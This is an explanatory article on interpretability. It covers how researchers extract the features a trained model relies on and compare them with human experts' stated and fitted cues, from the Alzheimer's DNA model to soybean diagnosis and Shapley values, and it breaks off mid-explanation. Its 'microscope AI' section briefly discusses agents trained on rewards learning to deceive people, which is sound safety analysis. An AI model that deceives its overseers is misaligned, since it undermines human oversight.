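# What learned models rely on, and how it compares with what human experts rely on

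## What does it mean to ask a model what it relies on, and why do it?

The company Prima Mente trained an AI model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood samples. The interpretability company Goodfire then examined the model's internals and found that it relied mainly on patterns in the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire used this finding to build a simple classifier that people can read, which performed better on an independent group of people than the kinds of biomarker reported earlier.

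Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Much of it is meant to help engineers repair a model or check that it is safe. A smaller line of work studies models to learn about their subject matter, such as blood, chess positions or turbulent air. Models now beat specialists at some tasks, and may do so using signals that no specialist has described. If researchers can find those signals and compare them with the ones specialists use, people could learn something new about the subject.

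### Parameters and features

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Write the model as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (say, the DNA fragments in one blood sample) and $\theta$ is the full list of parameters. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the sample is to come from someone with Alzheimer's. Before training, $\theta$ is random and the scores are worthless. Training repeats a short loop. The computer runs a batch of samples with known answers through the formula and computes one number, the loss $L$, which grows as the scores move away from the answers. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

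$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla L$ collects all the slopes and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many rounds, the scores fit the answers. No one ever tells the model to measure fragment length or anything else.

Pleiades, the model in the Alzheimer's case, has 7 billion parameters, according to the trade magazine GEN. Anyone who has the file can print them. Reading them at one per second would take about 220 years, but the bigger problem is that the number at a given place in the list has no meaning of its own. If you swap two of a network's internal units, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, many of the numbers move to different places, but the model still gives the same output for every input. In a simple regression of house prices, by contrast, the coefficient on floor area is a price per square metre,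 because a person assigned it to floor area beforehand.

A feature is a property of the input that a model or a person can use to decide, such as the length of a DNA fragment, a curved edge in a photograph or the safety of a king in chess. Features are useful to ask about because people can state them, measure them without the model and argue about them with colleagues. Asking what a model relies on means asking which features, if changed, would change its output. This is a stricter test than asking what a network contains, because a network can carry information that does not affect its answer.

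### How much signal a model has found

Before anyone asks which features a model relies on, it helps to know whether the model is any good. The usual yardstick in medicine is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x^{+}) > f(x^{-})\big)$$

with ties counting half. Suppose three patients with a disease get the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy people get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. The patient has the higher score in eight of them; only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 comes out wrong. The AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

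The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A doctor who ranks the same six people by suspicion also gets an AUC, so the doctor and the model can be compared on the same scale. However, a clinic cannot work out from an AUC of 0.89 how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off it would use.

The AUC also doesn't show where the signal lies. One model could reach 0.89 by using fragment length, and another by using traces of which laboratory handled the sample. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) lists among its open questions whether people are justified in believing an AI system's outputs, and how such a system can help them understand the world better. A high AUC on fresh data helps answer the first question but does almost nothing to answer the second.

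### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the field its standard picture of the problem. In a 2022 keynote, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarised, she drew two overlapping circles, which form three regions. One circle, M, holds everything machines represent, and the other, H, everything humans represent.

The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what the model and human experts share. A feature found there is not new to experts, but its presence in the model can still be evidence that it tracks something real. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, yet Kim's team found a broad range of human chess concepts in its network. Since AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts, their presence suggests that they track something real about chess. The same overlap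 in a model trained on doctors' own judgments would be much weaker evidence, because the model may only have learned to imitate doctors.

The region H − M belongs to people alone. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, illustrated the gap with two people from different cultures and the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. An outsider has to know a good deal about Korean culture to understand it. In a medical comparison, an expert feature might fall in this region simply because the model never had the information. A neurologist notices how a patient walks into the room, for example, but a blood sample contains no trace of that. The model may also have had the information and not used it. In that case, either training missed something useful, or the experts have been relying on a sign that does not help.

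The whole programme aims at M − H, the region that only machines have. Kim's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which astonished the commentators. In her account, Go players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Whether people can use a feature on a new case is therefore a sensible test of whether it has entered H.

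The circles are a simplification. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) explicitly uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. H is not a single set either, since good doctors disagree with each other. The machine-only region, as the paper defines it, also includes new connections between old concepts. Fragment length looks like an example of this, because a laboratory can measure it without a neural network, and the model contributed the weight it gave to fragment length in one particular diagnosis.

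A model-only feature is one that a model relies on and experts have not described. When researchers report one, it may be a discovery. It may also be a shortcut, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray, which predicts the answer in the data at hand for a reason nobody cares about. Or it may be an artifact of the method used to find it and not be in the model at all.

An experiment that Kim described demonstrates the last possibility. It tested attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. For a photograph, the result is a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Kim and her colleagues replaced the parameters of a trained image network with random numbers, which made its predictions meaningless. The maps from the randomized network were virtually indistinguishable from those of the original. If the outline of a bird appears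 in both maps, it comes from the photograph and the method, and is not evidence of what the network learned. Attribution methods can also miss features that the model uses. Later work that Kim presented proved that a pixel with zero attribution can still affect the output, so a feature may seem to be used only by humans when the model also relies on it.

Each explanation predicts something different. A by-product of the method should also appear when the method is applied to a scrambled network. A shortcut should fail where the coincidence it depends on is absent, for instance at another hospital. A discovery should pass both checks and eventually make sense to someone in the field. Testing on an independent group in the Alzheimer's case is a check of the second kind. It makes a quirk of one dataset a less likely explanation, though two groups whose samples were handled similarly could share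 the same quirk.

### Machines as teachers

Schut and colleagues propose treating AI systems as "learning machines" and demanding that they teach people the principles behind their decisions. A program that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is already useful. If doctors also learned its rationale, they could combine it with their own strengths, especially generalising to situations new to the program, and medicine might advance.

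They also note that a machine can outperform people because it computes more, reasons in a new way over familiar knowledge, or has knowledge that people lack. People can learn from the machine only in the last two cases. They have nothing to learn from a chess engine that wins by examining millions of positions, and the same caution applies to any model whose advantage comes from never tiring or from weighing four hundred weak signs at once.

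Chess was the test bed because it has clear results, ratings that identify the best players, and positions that can be used as quiz questions. Four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices in example positions. The experiment is small, but it shows that humans can learn at least some of what is in M − H.

Kim's second reason for the project is safety. She argued in her 2023 talk that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from the same region as move 37, so people who explore only the overlap will be unprepared for it. She thought earlier interpretability research, including some of her own, had forced everything a machine does into terms people already had. In her ICLR abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, she had called for a language that lets people learn from AI and be inspired by it. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) turned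 this into a proposal for neologisms, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. New words are useful in practice because a search that can return only features with existing names will miss those that have no name yet.

### Microscope AI

A related idea, "microscope AI", grew out of worries about dangerous AI. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, wanted to use machine learning as a microscope. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote down Olah's views in 2019 after long exchanges with him. Olah credited Nick Cammarata with the name and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

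The microscope proposal is to train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Hubinger contrasts this with an "oracle", a system that answers questions. Google Translate is a kind of oracle, since it takes in text and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, and nobody would need the translations.

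The argument that this is safer than building an agent, a system that takes actions itself, runs roughly as follows.

1. Training an agent strengthens whatever internal computation leads to rewarded results. In a capable agent this may come to include predicting how people will react, and so also deceiving them.
2. A purely predictive model trains on data that already exist. Its outputs change nothing in the world, so training gives it no reward for influencing anyone.
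3. After training, nobody connects the model to tools or follows its advice. Researchers read its internals, and they choose what to look at.
4. Whatever they find passes through human judgement before it has any effect, and they can test it like any other hypothesis.

The second step is the most important and the least secure. In a 2020 comparison of safety proposals, Hubinger added the condition that researchers verify that the model performs no optimisation, meaning no internal search for whatever best serves some objective. He doubted that anyone can cleanly separate models that optimise from models that don't. A model good enough to predict which action would be best for a certain person probably has to run such a search. Readers of the 2019 account also worried that what researchers find inside a very capable model could mislead them.

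AlphaZero is not a microscope in this strict sense, because DeepMind trained it to act, though only on a chessboard, and researchers examined its internals afterwards. Olah told one reader of the 2019 account that agents trained by trial and error have a much wider range of possible accidents than other models do. Others then asked why researchers could not still use such an agent as a microscope, since they can inspect it after training without connecting it to anything.

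Olah had modest hopes for the microscope, which he ranked last of four ways interpretability could help with safety, behind catching faults before release, designing models deliberately, and giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer. He also agreed that microscopes would probably lose to agents in economic competition. Hubinger's 2020 comparison is a little more favorable. It suggests that better understanding might be enough where people must make a few large decisions, but that it can't replace a system that controls a robot's hand or makes thousands of small choices a day.

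Olah also conjectured that how easily people can understand a model depends on how capable it is. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts get crisper up to about human level, and beyond that they stay crisp but become increasingly alien. If he is right, the features that experts would gain most from are also the hardest to understand.

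### The objection from size

Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argues bluntly against the microscope. Researchers had worked out the algorithm that one image classifier, InceptionV1, uses to detect curves. Steiner expects them to stall if they try to build up from curves to nose shapes and fur texture, and finally to how the network tells dogs from cats, because "neural networks leak". Nearly everything in them connects weakly to nearly everything else, and the weak connections matter. A few large flows of information account for much of what a network does, with successively smaller corrections added to them. A network is far bigger than any account of it that a person could hold in mind, and it uses at least some of the extra size. Steiner predicts that if someone swapped what they believed were the dog and cat features, the result would be brittle, with information leaking around the edit.

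One participant in the discussion replied that a fifth of a network's circuits probably account for four fifths of what it does, and that automated tools could take over much of the search. Steiner accepted the proportion but said it doesn't help, because much of a language model's important cognition goes into reducing the loss by the last hundredth of a bit. That part is tiny by any overall measure but very complicated.

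This objection is strong when the goal is to check that a model is safe, because an auditor who understands 95% of a system can't vouch for the rest, which could contain problems. It matters less to someone who wants to learn from the model. Fragment length is worth knowing about even if nobody ever understands the rest of Pleiades. Another, more general reply in the same debate was to discard whatever does not fit into human understanding and go forward with the part that does. When a listener asked Kim why people should not learn all of M, she similarly said that it is too big and that some of it may be beyond human intelligence, so researchers have to choose what to study.

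Still, the objection leaves a problem for learners too. The large, legible flows may be the ones experts already know, and the model's advantage may come from thousands of small corrections that no one could teach. One can test this by building a proxy model, a simple readable model that uses only the extracted features, and comparing its AUC with that of the original. A small gap means that the features contain most of the predictive signal.

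### Does understanding speed up AI?

The other worry is that people who understand their models will build stronger ones sooner. Olah accepted that this would probably happen but bet that the benefits would outweigh it. He thought the effect depended on whether researchers who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error produces. If they can, progress will speed up, but the field will also shift towards designing systems deliberately, which he expected to help safety considerably. If they can't, progress will speed up little. His experience in 2019 suggested that they can't. His team had found a cluster of units in InceptionV1 that respond to three-dimensional curvature and concluded that adding units there might help. Meanwhile, he said, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

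One reader was not reassured, and suggested that some understanding could be worse than none if it is enough to make systems more powerful but not enough to control them. Another said the debate had confused knowing what a particular trained model has learned with knowing why a certain design trains well. Only the second clearly speeds up AI, though many people expect the first to lead to it.

That expectation looks better supported now than it did in 2019. According to a podcast summary, Web Directions' *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's finding, also uses interpretability to shape how models train, has removed parameters tied to memorisation to improve general reasoning, and publishes its research selectively. But the Alzheimer's finding is about blood, and knowing that fragment length matters doesn't help anyone build a stronger network, so the worry applies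 far more to the tools than to what people learn with them.

### The programme in 2026

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) restate the case for asking what models rely on, as it applies to science and engineering. If machines can represent physical systems better than human models do, they ask, "can we, in turn, learn from the learners?" They see three uses: discovering mechanisms and equations, improving designs, and certifying systems that people must be able to trust.

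Their version differs from the earlier ones mainly in its insistence on causes. An attribution shows what contributed to the model's output, but finding what produces the effect in nature requires interventions and causal analysis. They also warn that explanations can be illusory, especially those that mimic human reasoning, and want researchers to test whether every explanation matches what the model computes. They would give up some accuracy for a simple mechanism that generalises. Their example of this, Kepler, is historically wrong, since his tables predicted the planets far better than Ptolemy's system did. Galileo is a better example, because his law of falling bodies ignored the air, which physicists could add later.

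One of their cases departs entirely from Olah's plan, in that the extracted feature passed from one AI system to another and people did not need to understand it. Engineers used attribution to find the structures that matter most in a turbulent flow, then rewarded a second system for acting on those structures. The second system controlled the flow very effectively.

Others think the future lies with machines that do the whole job. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sees the frontier as combining existing abilities into agents that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs, whereas a predictive model works on a problem people have defined, with data people have picked. Companies have moved the same way. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, and MIT Technology Review Japan's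 *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) observed that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers, and no longer as tools like a microscope.

Olah's guess that agents would win the competition has held up well so far. But their success makes reading models more urgent, because it adds to the results that come without an explanation. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in the near future that no physicist can understand. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" but does not think it is inevitable. He argues that tools, which may themselves be AI systems, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

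## How well can experts say what they rely on?

To compare a model with experts, researchers need to know which features each relies on. Asking the experts may not produce a full list, because people who are good at something often can't say how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how.

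Expert features are the ones that specialists already name, measure or teach. If experts also use features they have never put into words, a list taken from textbooks and interviews will omit them.

### The trouble with interviews

The builders of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules and apply them to new cases, ran into this problem early. To get the rules, an engineer typically interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, tested them and came back with the mistakes. Michalski and Chilausky (1999, first published in 1980) complained that this took a lot of time and effort. *A Composite Approach to Inducing Knowledge for Expert Systems Design* describes the same step as a bottleneck for the whole field.

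Part of the difficulty is that experts describe how likely something is in words, while a program has to be given numbers. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives the example of an expert who thinks a disease called bacterial pustule is most likely in August, less likely in July or September, even less likely in June, and quite unlikely in other months. In the program's rule, August counts 1, July and September 0.8, June 0.6, and the remaining months 0.2. The expert's description doesn't determine whether July should count 0.8 or 0.7.

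Specialists can also be wrong about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Some subjects were unaware of what had influenced them, even when the influence was large. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement mostly report a cause that seems plausible. An expert who does this will tend to give the textbook explanation. Critics answered that some of the statistics were unsound and that a reanalysis of one experiment found subjects who did know what had influenced them. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access. The dispute was awkward for researchers, who had just gone back to asking people to think aloud while they chose (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977, *Behavioral Decision Theory*).

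### Policy capturing

Psychologists had meanwhile developed a way round the interview, called policy capturing. The researcher shows an expert many cases, each described by the same few cues, and records a numerical judgement for each. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements:

$$J_i = b_0 + b_1x_{i1} + b_2x_{i2} + \dots + b_Kx_{iK} + e_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the expert's judgement of case $i$, $x_{ik}$ is the value of cue $k$ in that case, and $e_i$ is the error, the part of the judgement that the formula doesn't reproduce. The fitted weights $b$ minimize the sum of the squared errors. The calculation doesn't use the true answers, so the weights describe the expert's judgements rather than the disease.

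Suppose a doctor rates how suspicious eight moles look on a scale from 0 to 100. The moles differ in whether they have an irregular border, have more than one colour, and are wider than 6 millimetres.

| Irregular border | Several colours | Wide | Doctor's rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 12 | 10 |
| no | no | yes | 13 | 15 |
| no | yes | no | 22 | 25 |
| no | yes | yes | 33 | 30 |
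| yes | no | no | 58 | 60 |
| yes | no | yes | 67 | 65 |
| yes | yes | no | 78 | 75 |
| yes | yes | yes | 77 | 80 |

The four moles with an irregular border have an average rating of 70, and the four without have an average of 20. The difference, 50, is the weight of the border. In the same way colour gets 15 and width gets 5. (Plain averages work here only because every combination occurs exactly once.) With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the doctor's policy is:

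$$J = 10 + 50\,(\text{border}) + 15\,(\text{colour}) + 5\,(\text{width})$$

The weights are about 71%, 21% and 7% of the total. If the doctor had said beforehand that border counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the stated weights would be far too even.

Real experts tend to make the same mistake. Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971) surveyed a field of several hundred studies. In the studies that compared the weights judges said they gave to cues with the weights fitted to their judgements, judges overestimated how much they used minor cues and underestimated how much they depended on a few major ones. The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested in 1964 that this happens because people remember having considered each factor at some point, but fail to notice that they seldom consider more than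 one or two at once. Researchers can now run the same comparison on a language model, since it also gives both judgements and reasons.

Fitted weights can also misrepresent what a doctor relies on. In real patients, wide moles tend to have irregular borders, and when two cues rise and fall together, a regression can't reliably show which of them the doctor uses. It also can't reliably estimate the weight of a cue that barely varies in the sample, and it leaves out any cue that wasn't recorded.

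### A formula that beats the person it copies

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula fitted to an expert's judgements could predict better than the expert. He reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, then correlated both the ratings and the formula's outputs with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

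The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The gap is small, but 86% of the formulas did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. Most formulas still did better when tested on patients who hadn't been used to fit them. The share was again 86% when Goldberg fitted the formulas on half the patients and tested them on the other half, and 72% when only a tenth of the patients were used for fitting.

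The copy can win because it is perfectly consistent. Psychologists get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only lower accuracy, and the regression averages them out. The formula also loses something, namely any valid judgement that doesn't fit a weighted sum, such as noticing that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low. An equation from earlier work on judgement shows how the two effects trade off:

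$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{person}} = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_s$ is the correlation between the person's ratings and their own formula, and $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the true answer. $G$ is the agreement between those two weighted sums. $C$ is the agreement between the parts of the ratings and the true answers that the sums don't predict, so it measures valid judgement that is more complicated than a weighted sum. Goldberg's averages were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$, which makes the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.05. The psychologists knew something that was left out of their formulas, but they lost slightly more by departing from those formulas.

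This explanation also fits what happened when Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings. The average reached 0.35, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error that the formula could remove. Such a formula also can't correct a mistake that the experts share, because it copies the mistake. A simple combination of five scales, chosen by studying the actual diagnoses, reached 0.44, better than every psychologist and every formula fitted to their ratings.

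A formula fitted to someone's judgments doesn't necessarily describe how they think. Goldberg recalls an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people a deliberately complicated rule about the size, shape and colour of objects. One person's answers correlated 0.84 with the right ones, and a weighted sum fitted to those answers correlated 0.89, although the rule was not a weighted sum. Accurate predictions don't establish the weights either. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defends formulas that give every cue the same weight, and these often predict well. So two experts, or an expert and a model, can agree on most cases while weighting the cues quite differently.

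### Soybeans

Michalski and Chilausky made an early direct comparison between rules stated by an expert and rules a computer learned from cases. The task was to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 35 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of the sores on the stem. To get the expert's rules, the researchers interviewed a plant pathologist and wrote down how the pathologist made a diagnosis. To get the learned rules, they gave a program 290 diagnosed plants, and it searched for combinations of conditions that identified each disease. According to *Simple data mining examples and datasets* (Chakrabarti, 2009), the researchers chose training plants that were very different from one another.

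The stated rules were fairly sophisticated. Each rule divided a disease's signs into significant ones, which together counted for 80% of the score, and confirmatory ones, which counted for 20%. The significant signs of powdery mildew were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface, and a date in August or September. The confirmatory signs were dry weather and a temperature at or above normal. A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two confirmatory signs scored $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The system proposed the disease with the highest score and listed close runners-up as alternatives.

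On 340 test plants, the learned rules ranked the right disease first in 97.6% of cases, and the pathologist's stated rules did so in 71.8%. If a listed alternative also counts as correct, the figures are 100% and 96.9%. The pathologist's rules were much worse at ranking the right disease first than at listing it, which suggests that the pathologist could name relevant signs but not say exactly how much each one counted.

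The learned rules also looked different. To illustrate their notation, Michalski and colleagues give a natural description of purple seed stain as abnormal seeds with a purple discoloration, in September or October. The learned rule could diagnose the disease from normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, without mentioning purple. This is an odd description of the disease, but those features were probably enough to distinguish it from the other diseases in the data.

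In this study, a correct answer was one that matched a pathologist's diagnosis, and by Chakrabarti's account the same pathologist gave the interview. The learned rules, like Goldberg's formulas, copied the expert's decisions, and they did so far more accurately than the expert's own description of the work. The study therefore doesn't quite show a machine beating an expert, though people often cite it that way. Chakrabarti adds that the pathologist "allegedly" adopted the learned rules afterwards.

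The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The engineers put the stated rules into their own notation, which may have introduced some of the errors. The researchers also chose the scoring method and the minimum score separately for each set of rules, by trial and error. Mooney (1990) found 19 diseases in the data, four more than the paper reported, and could not find out why.

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later tried and failed to reproduce the published scores for the stated rules using the public version of the data. Bloedorn (1992) passed on Edwards's findings in *Soybean data explanation*. In 144 cases, plants were recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting these contradictions hardly changed the accuracy of the stated rules. The rules found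 the right disease in about 83% of cases per disease, under a looser count that allowed several diagnoses per plant.

A disagreement between an expert and a model can be hard to interpret, as one of Edwards's puzzles shows. The pathologist's rule for the disease phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. In the public data, all ten cases that Edwards checked had normal or low rainfall, which supports the learned rule. But in a second file, from Michalski, all 17 cases had normal or high rainfall, which supports the pathologist. Edwards could not tell which file was right. Someone with only the public data might have concluded that the program had corrected an expert's error.

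### Recovering a chemist's rule of thumb

More recent work turns this kind of copying into a method for putting expertise into words. Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, applied it to crystals that contain flat layers of atoms in a square grid. Some of these are topological semimetals, in which two bands of allowed electron energies cross along a line, and which may be useful in sensors and energy conversion. Chemists on the team had earlier found a rule of thumb for spotting them, the tolerance factor:

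$$t = \frac{d_{\text{sq}}}{d_{\text{nn}}}$$

where $d_{\text{sq}}$ is the distance between neighbouring atoms in the layer and $d_{\text{nn}}$ is the distance from the layer to the nearest atom outside it. A small $t$ means that the layer is fairly isolated, and such crystals are usually semimetals. Around $t = 1$ the rule stops working well.

The team collected 879 compounds, described each by 12 basic properties, and had experts label it as a semimetal or not. They then trained a model that judges a compound by its similarity to labelled ones, and that learns what should count as similar:

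$$K(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^{T} M (x-x')\right]$$

$K$ is the similarity of compounds $x$ and $x'$, $\sigma^2$ sets its scale, and training adjusts the matrix $M$. The entry of $M$ for two different properties shows how they jointly affect similarity. If it is strongly negative, two compounds stay similar when both properties rise together, so similarity depends roughly on their ratio. If it is strongly positive, a rise in one property can offset a fall in the other, which suggests that similarity depends on their product. Five pairs of properties stood out, including $d_{\text{sq}}$ and $d_{\text{nn}}$, whose ratio is the chemists' own tolerance factor. Nobody had given that factor to the model.

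The other four descriptors were new. One compares the spacing in the layer with the size of its atoms, and separated the two classes better than the tolerance factor did. The remaining three involve electronegativity, which is how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons, and semimetals had intermediate values on all of them. The team interprets these values as signs of hypervalent bonds, which link more than two atoms. Chemists already knew that such bonds could occur in square layers but had not connected them with topological semimetals. When the team plotted one of the new descriptors against the tolerance factor, some compounds looked out of place, and closer study led the team to correct 48 labels.

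The team describes this as bottling an expert's intuition, which is only partly right. People chose the 12 properties and included both distances used in the tolerance factor, so the model had to find the right pair but not invent the quantities. The experts also assigned the labels by comparing each material's measured or calculated electron bands with a theoretical pattern, so the labels contain a lot of physics that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. The new descriptors may therefore describe the crystals more than anything the chemists were already doing without knowing it, but the experiment can't separate the two.

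### Reading expertise from a logbook

In *Reversing the Lens*, Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025) studied experts through their work logs, without asking them for any judgements. Operators at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California tune an X-ray laser by adjusting 27 settings, and between 2009 and 2022 they wrote about 350,000 log entries. The researchers extracted the entries about tuning and drew a network of settings for each of three groups: novices with less than a year of experience, operators with one to four years, and experts with more than four. Two settings were strongly linked if they often occurred together. An algorithm looked for clusters of settings with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

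The networks of settings had nearly the same three clusters in every group. One held the settings that steer the beam, another held those that affect its energy and compression, and the third held the rest. The groups differed within the clusters. Settings were closer together in the experts' network than in the novices', and most of the change came between the novices and the middle group. So even first-year operators know which settings belong together, and what they learn on the job is more detailed and probably harder to write in a manual.

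This is suggestive, but a log contains only what operators chose to write down, not everything they noticed on their screens. The published analysis also does not connect the networks to how well anyone tuned the beam. Rahman and colleagues want to repeat the analysis on other tasks before they generalise.

### When a feature is new only on paper

Experts may rely on a feature that neither they nor the textbooks mention. Suppose a model that detects skin cancer relies on the spacing of the hairs around a mole, and no article mentions this feature. Before reporting that only the model uses it, researchers should check whether dermatologists already respond to it. One way is to measure hair spacing and add it to the regression of the doctors' ratings. A clear weight would mean that the doctors react to hair spacing or to something correlated with it. A stricter test is to show them pairs of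 pictures that differ only in hair spacing and see whether their ratings change. Such checks are rare, though researchers who found a facial feature in a model did test whether experts already knew about it.

Comparing a model with what an expert claims to rely on can also make the two look more different than they are. The doctor in the invented example claims to give width 30% of the weight but actually gives it 7%. If a model ignores width, the comparison will show a large difference in how the two use it, when the real difference is small.

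How likely experts are to already use a feature depends partly on how the model learned. If it learned from experts' own judgements, as the soybean program did, an unfamiliar feature could well be one that experts use without being able to describe it. The feature is more likely to be new if the training labels come from biopsies or from what later happened to the patients, and more likely still if experts can't perceive it. For example, a neurologist examining a patient can't see the length of DNA fragments in the blood, so neurologists were not already using it at the bedside, though the finding may have other problems.

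## How are the features a model uses read out of it?

A model is in some ways easier to study than an expert. Researchers can run it on thousands of altered cases, which would tire an expert, and they can record every number it computes. Older methods change the model's inputs and observe its output, while most newer ones examine its internal computations. The results of all these methods apply only to the particular trained model studied, and another model that predicts just as well may use different features.

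### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), needs only a finished model and some cases with known answers. To find out how much a model depends on body temperature, for example, a researcher first measures its error on a group of patients. The researcher then shuffles the temperatures, so that each patient keeps their own age and blood pressure but gets someone else's temperature, and measures the error again. The importance of input $j$ is the increase:

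$$I_j = \text{error with input } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{original error}$$

A high score means that the model's accuracy depends on correct temperature values. A low score may mean that the model does not use temperature, or that another input carries the same information.

Suppose the records list temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model has to predict $z$, the temperature rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that uses only the Celsius column makes no errors. When the researcher shuffles that column, the model predicts $z'$, the rescaled temperature from a random record, and its mean squared error is the average of $(z'-z)^2$, which is 2. Another model rescales both columns and averages them. Shuffling Celsius changes its prediction to $(z'+z)/2$, which is off by $(z'-z)/2$, so the mean squared error is only $2/4 = 0.5$. Shuffling Fahrenheit also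 gives 0.5, so each column looks a quarter as important as temperature is. If the model averaged ten copies of the temperature, each would score $2/100 = 0.02$, and a researcher could easily dismiss every one of them even though the model uses only temperature.

Deleting either column and retraining the model is a worse test here, because the new model relies on the remaining column. The error doesn't rise at all, so both columns appear worthless.

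Shuffling the two columns together brings the score back to 2. This works if the researcher knows which inputs belong together, but real blood tests overlap only partly, and the overlap may go unnoticed. Cues that rise and fall together caused the same problem in the regressions on doctors' ratings.

Shuffling can also create impossible patients, such as someone two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's errors on them may show little about how it treats real ones. Some researchers therefore shuffle a value only among patients who have similar values for the other inputs. The score then measures what temperature adds to the other inputs, which is nothing if one of them duplicates it.

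### Shapley values

Permutation importance averages over a whole group, but a doctor may want to know why a model gave one patient a high score. Shapley values divide a single prediction among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into what became the most popular tool of this kind.

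The calculation starts from a value $v(S)$ for every possible subset $S$ of the inputs. This is how far the model's output lies above its average when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Input $i$ then gets the credit

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The square brackets hold what $i$ adds to the inputs already in $S$. The formula amounts to letting the inputs arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds when it arrives.

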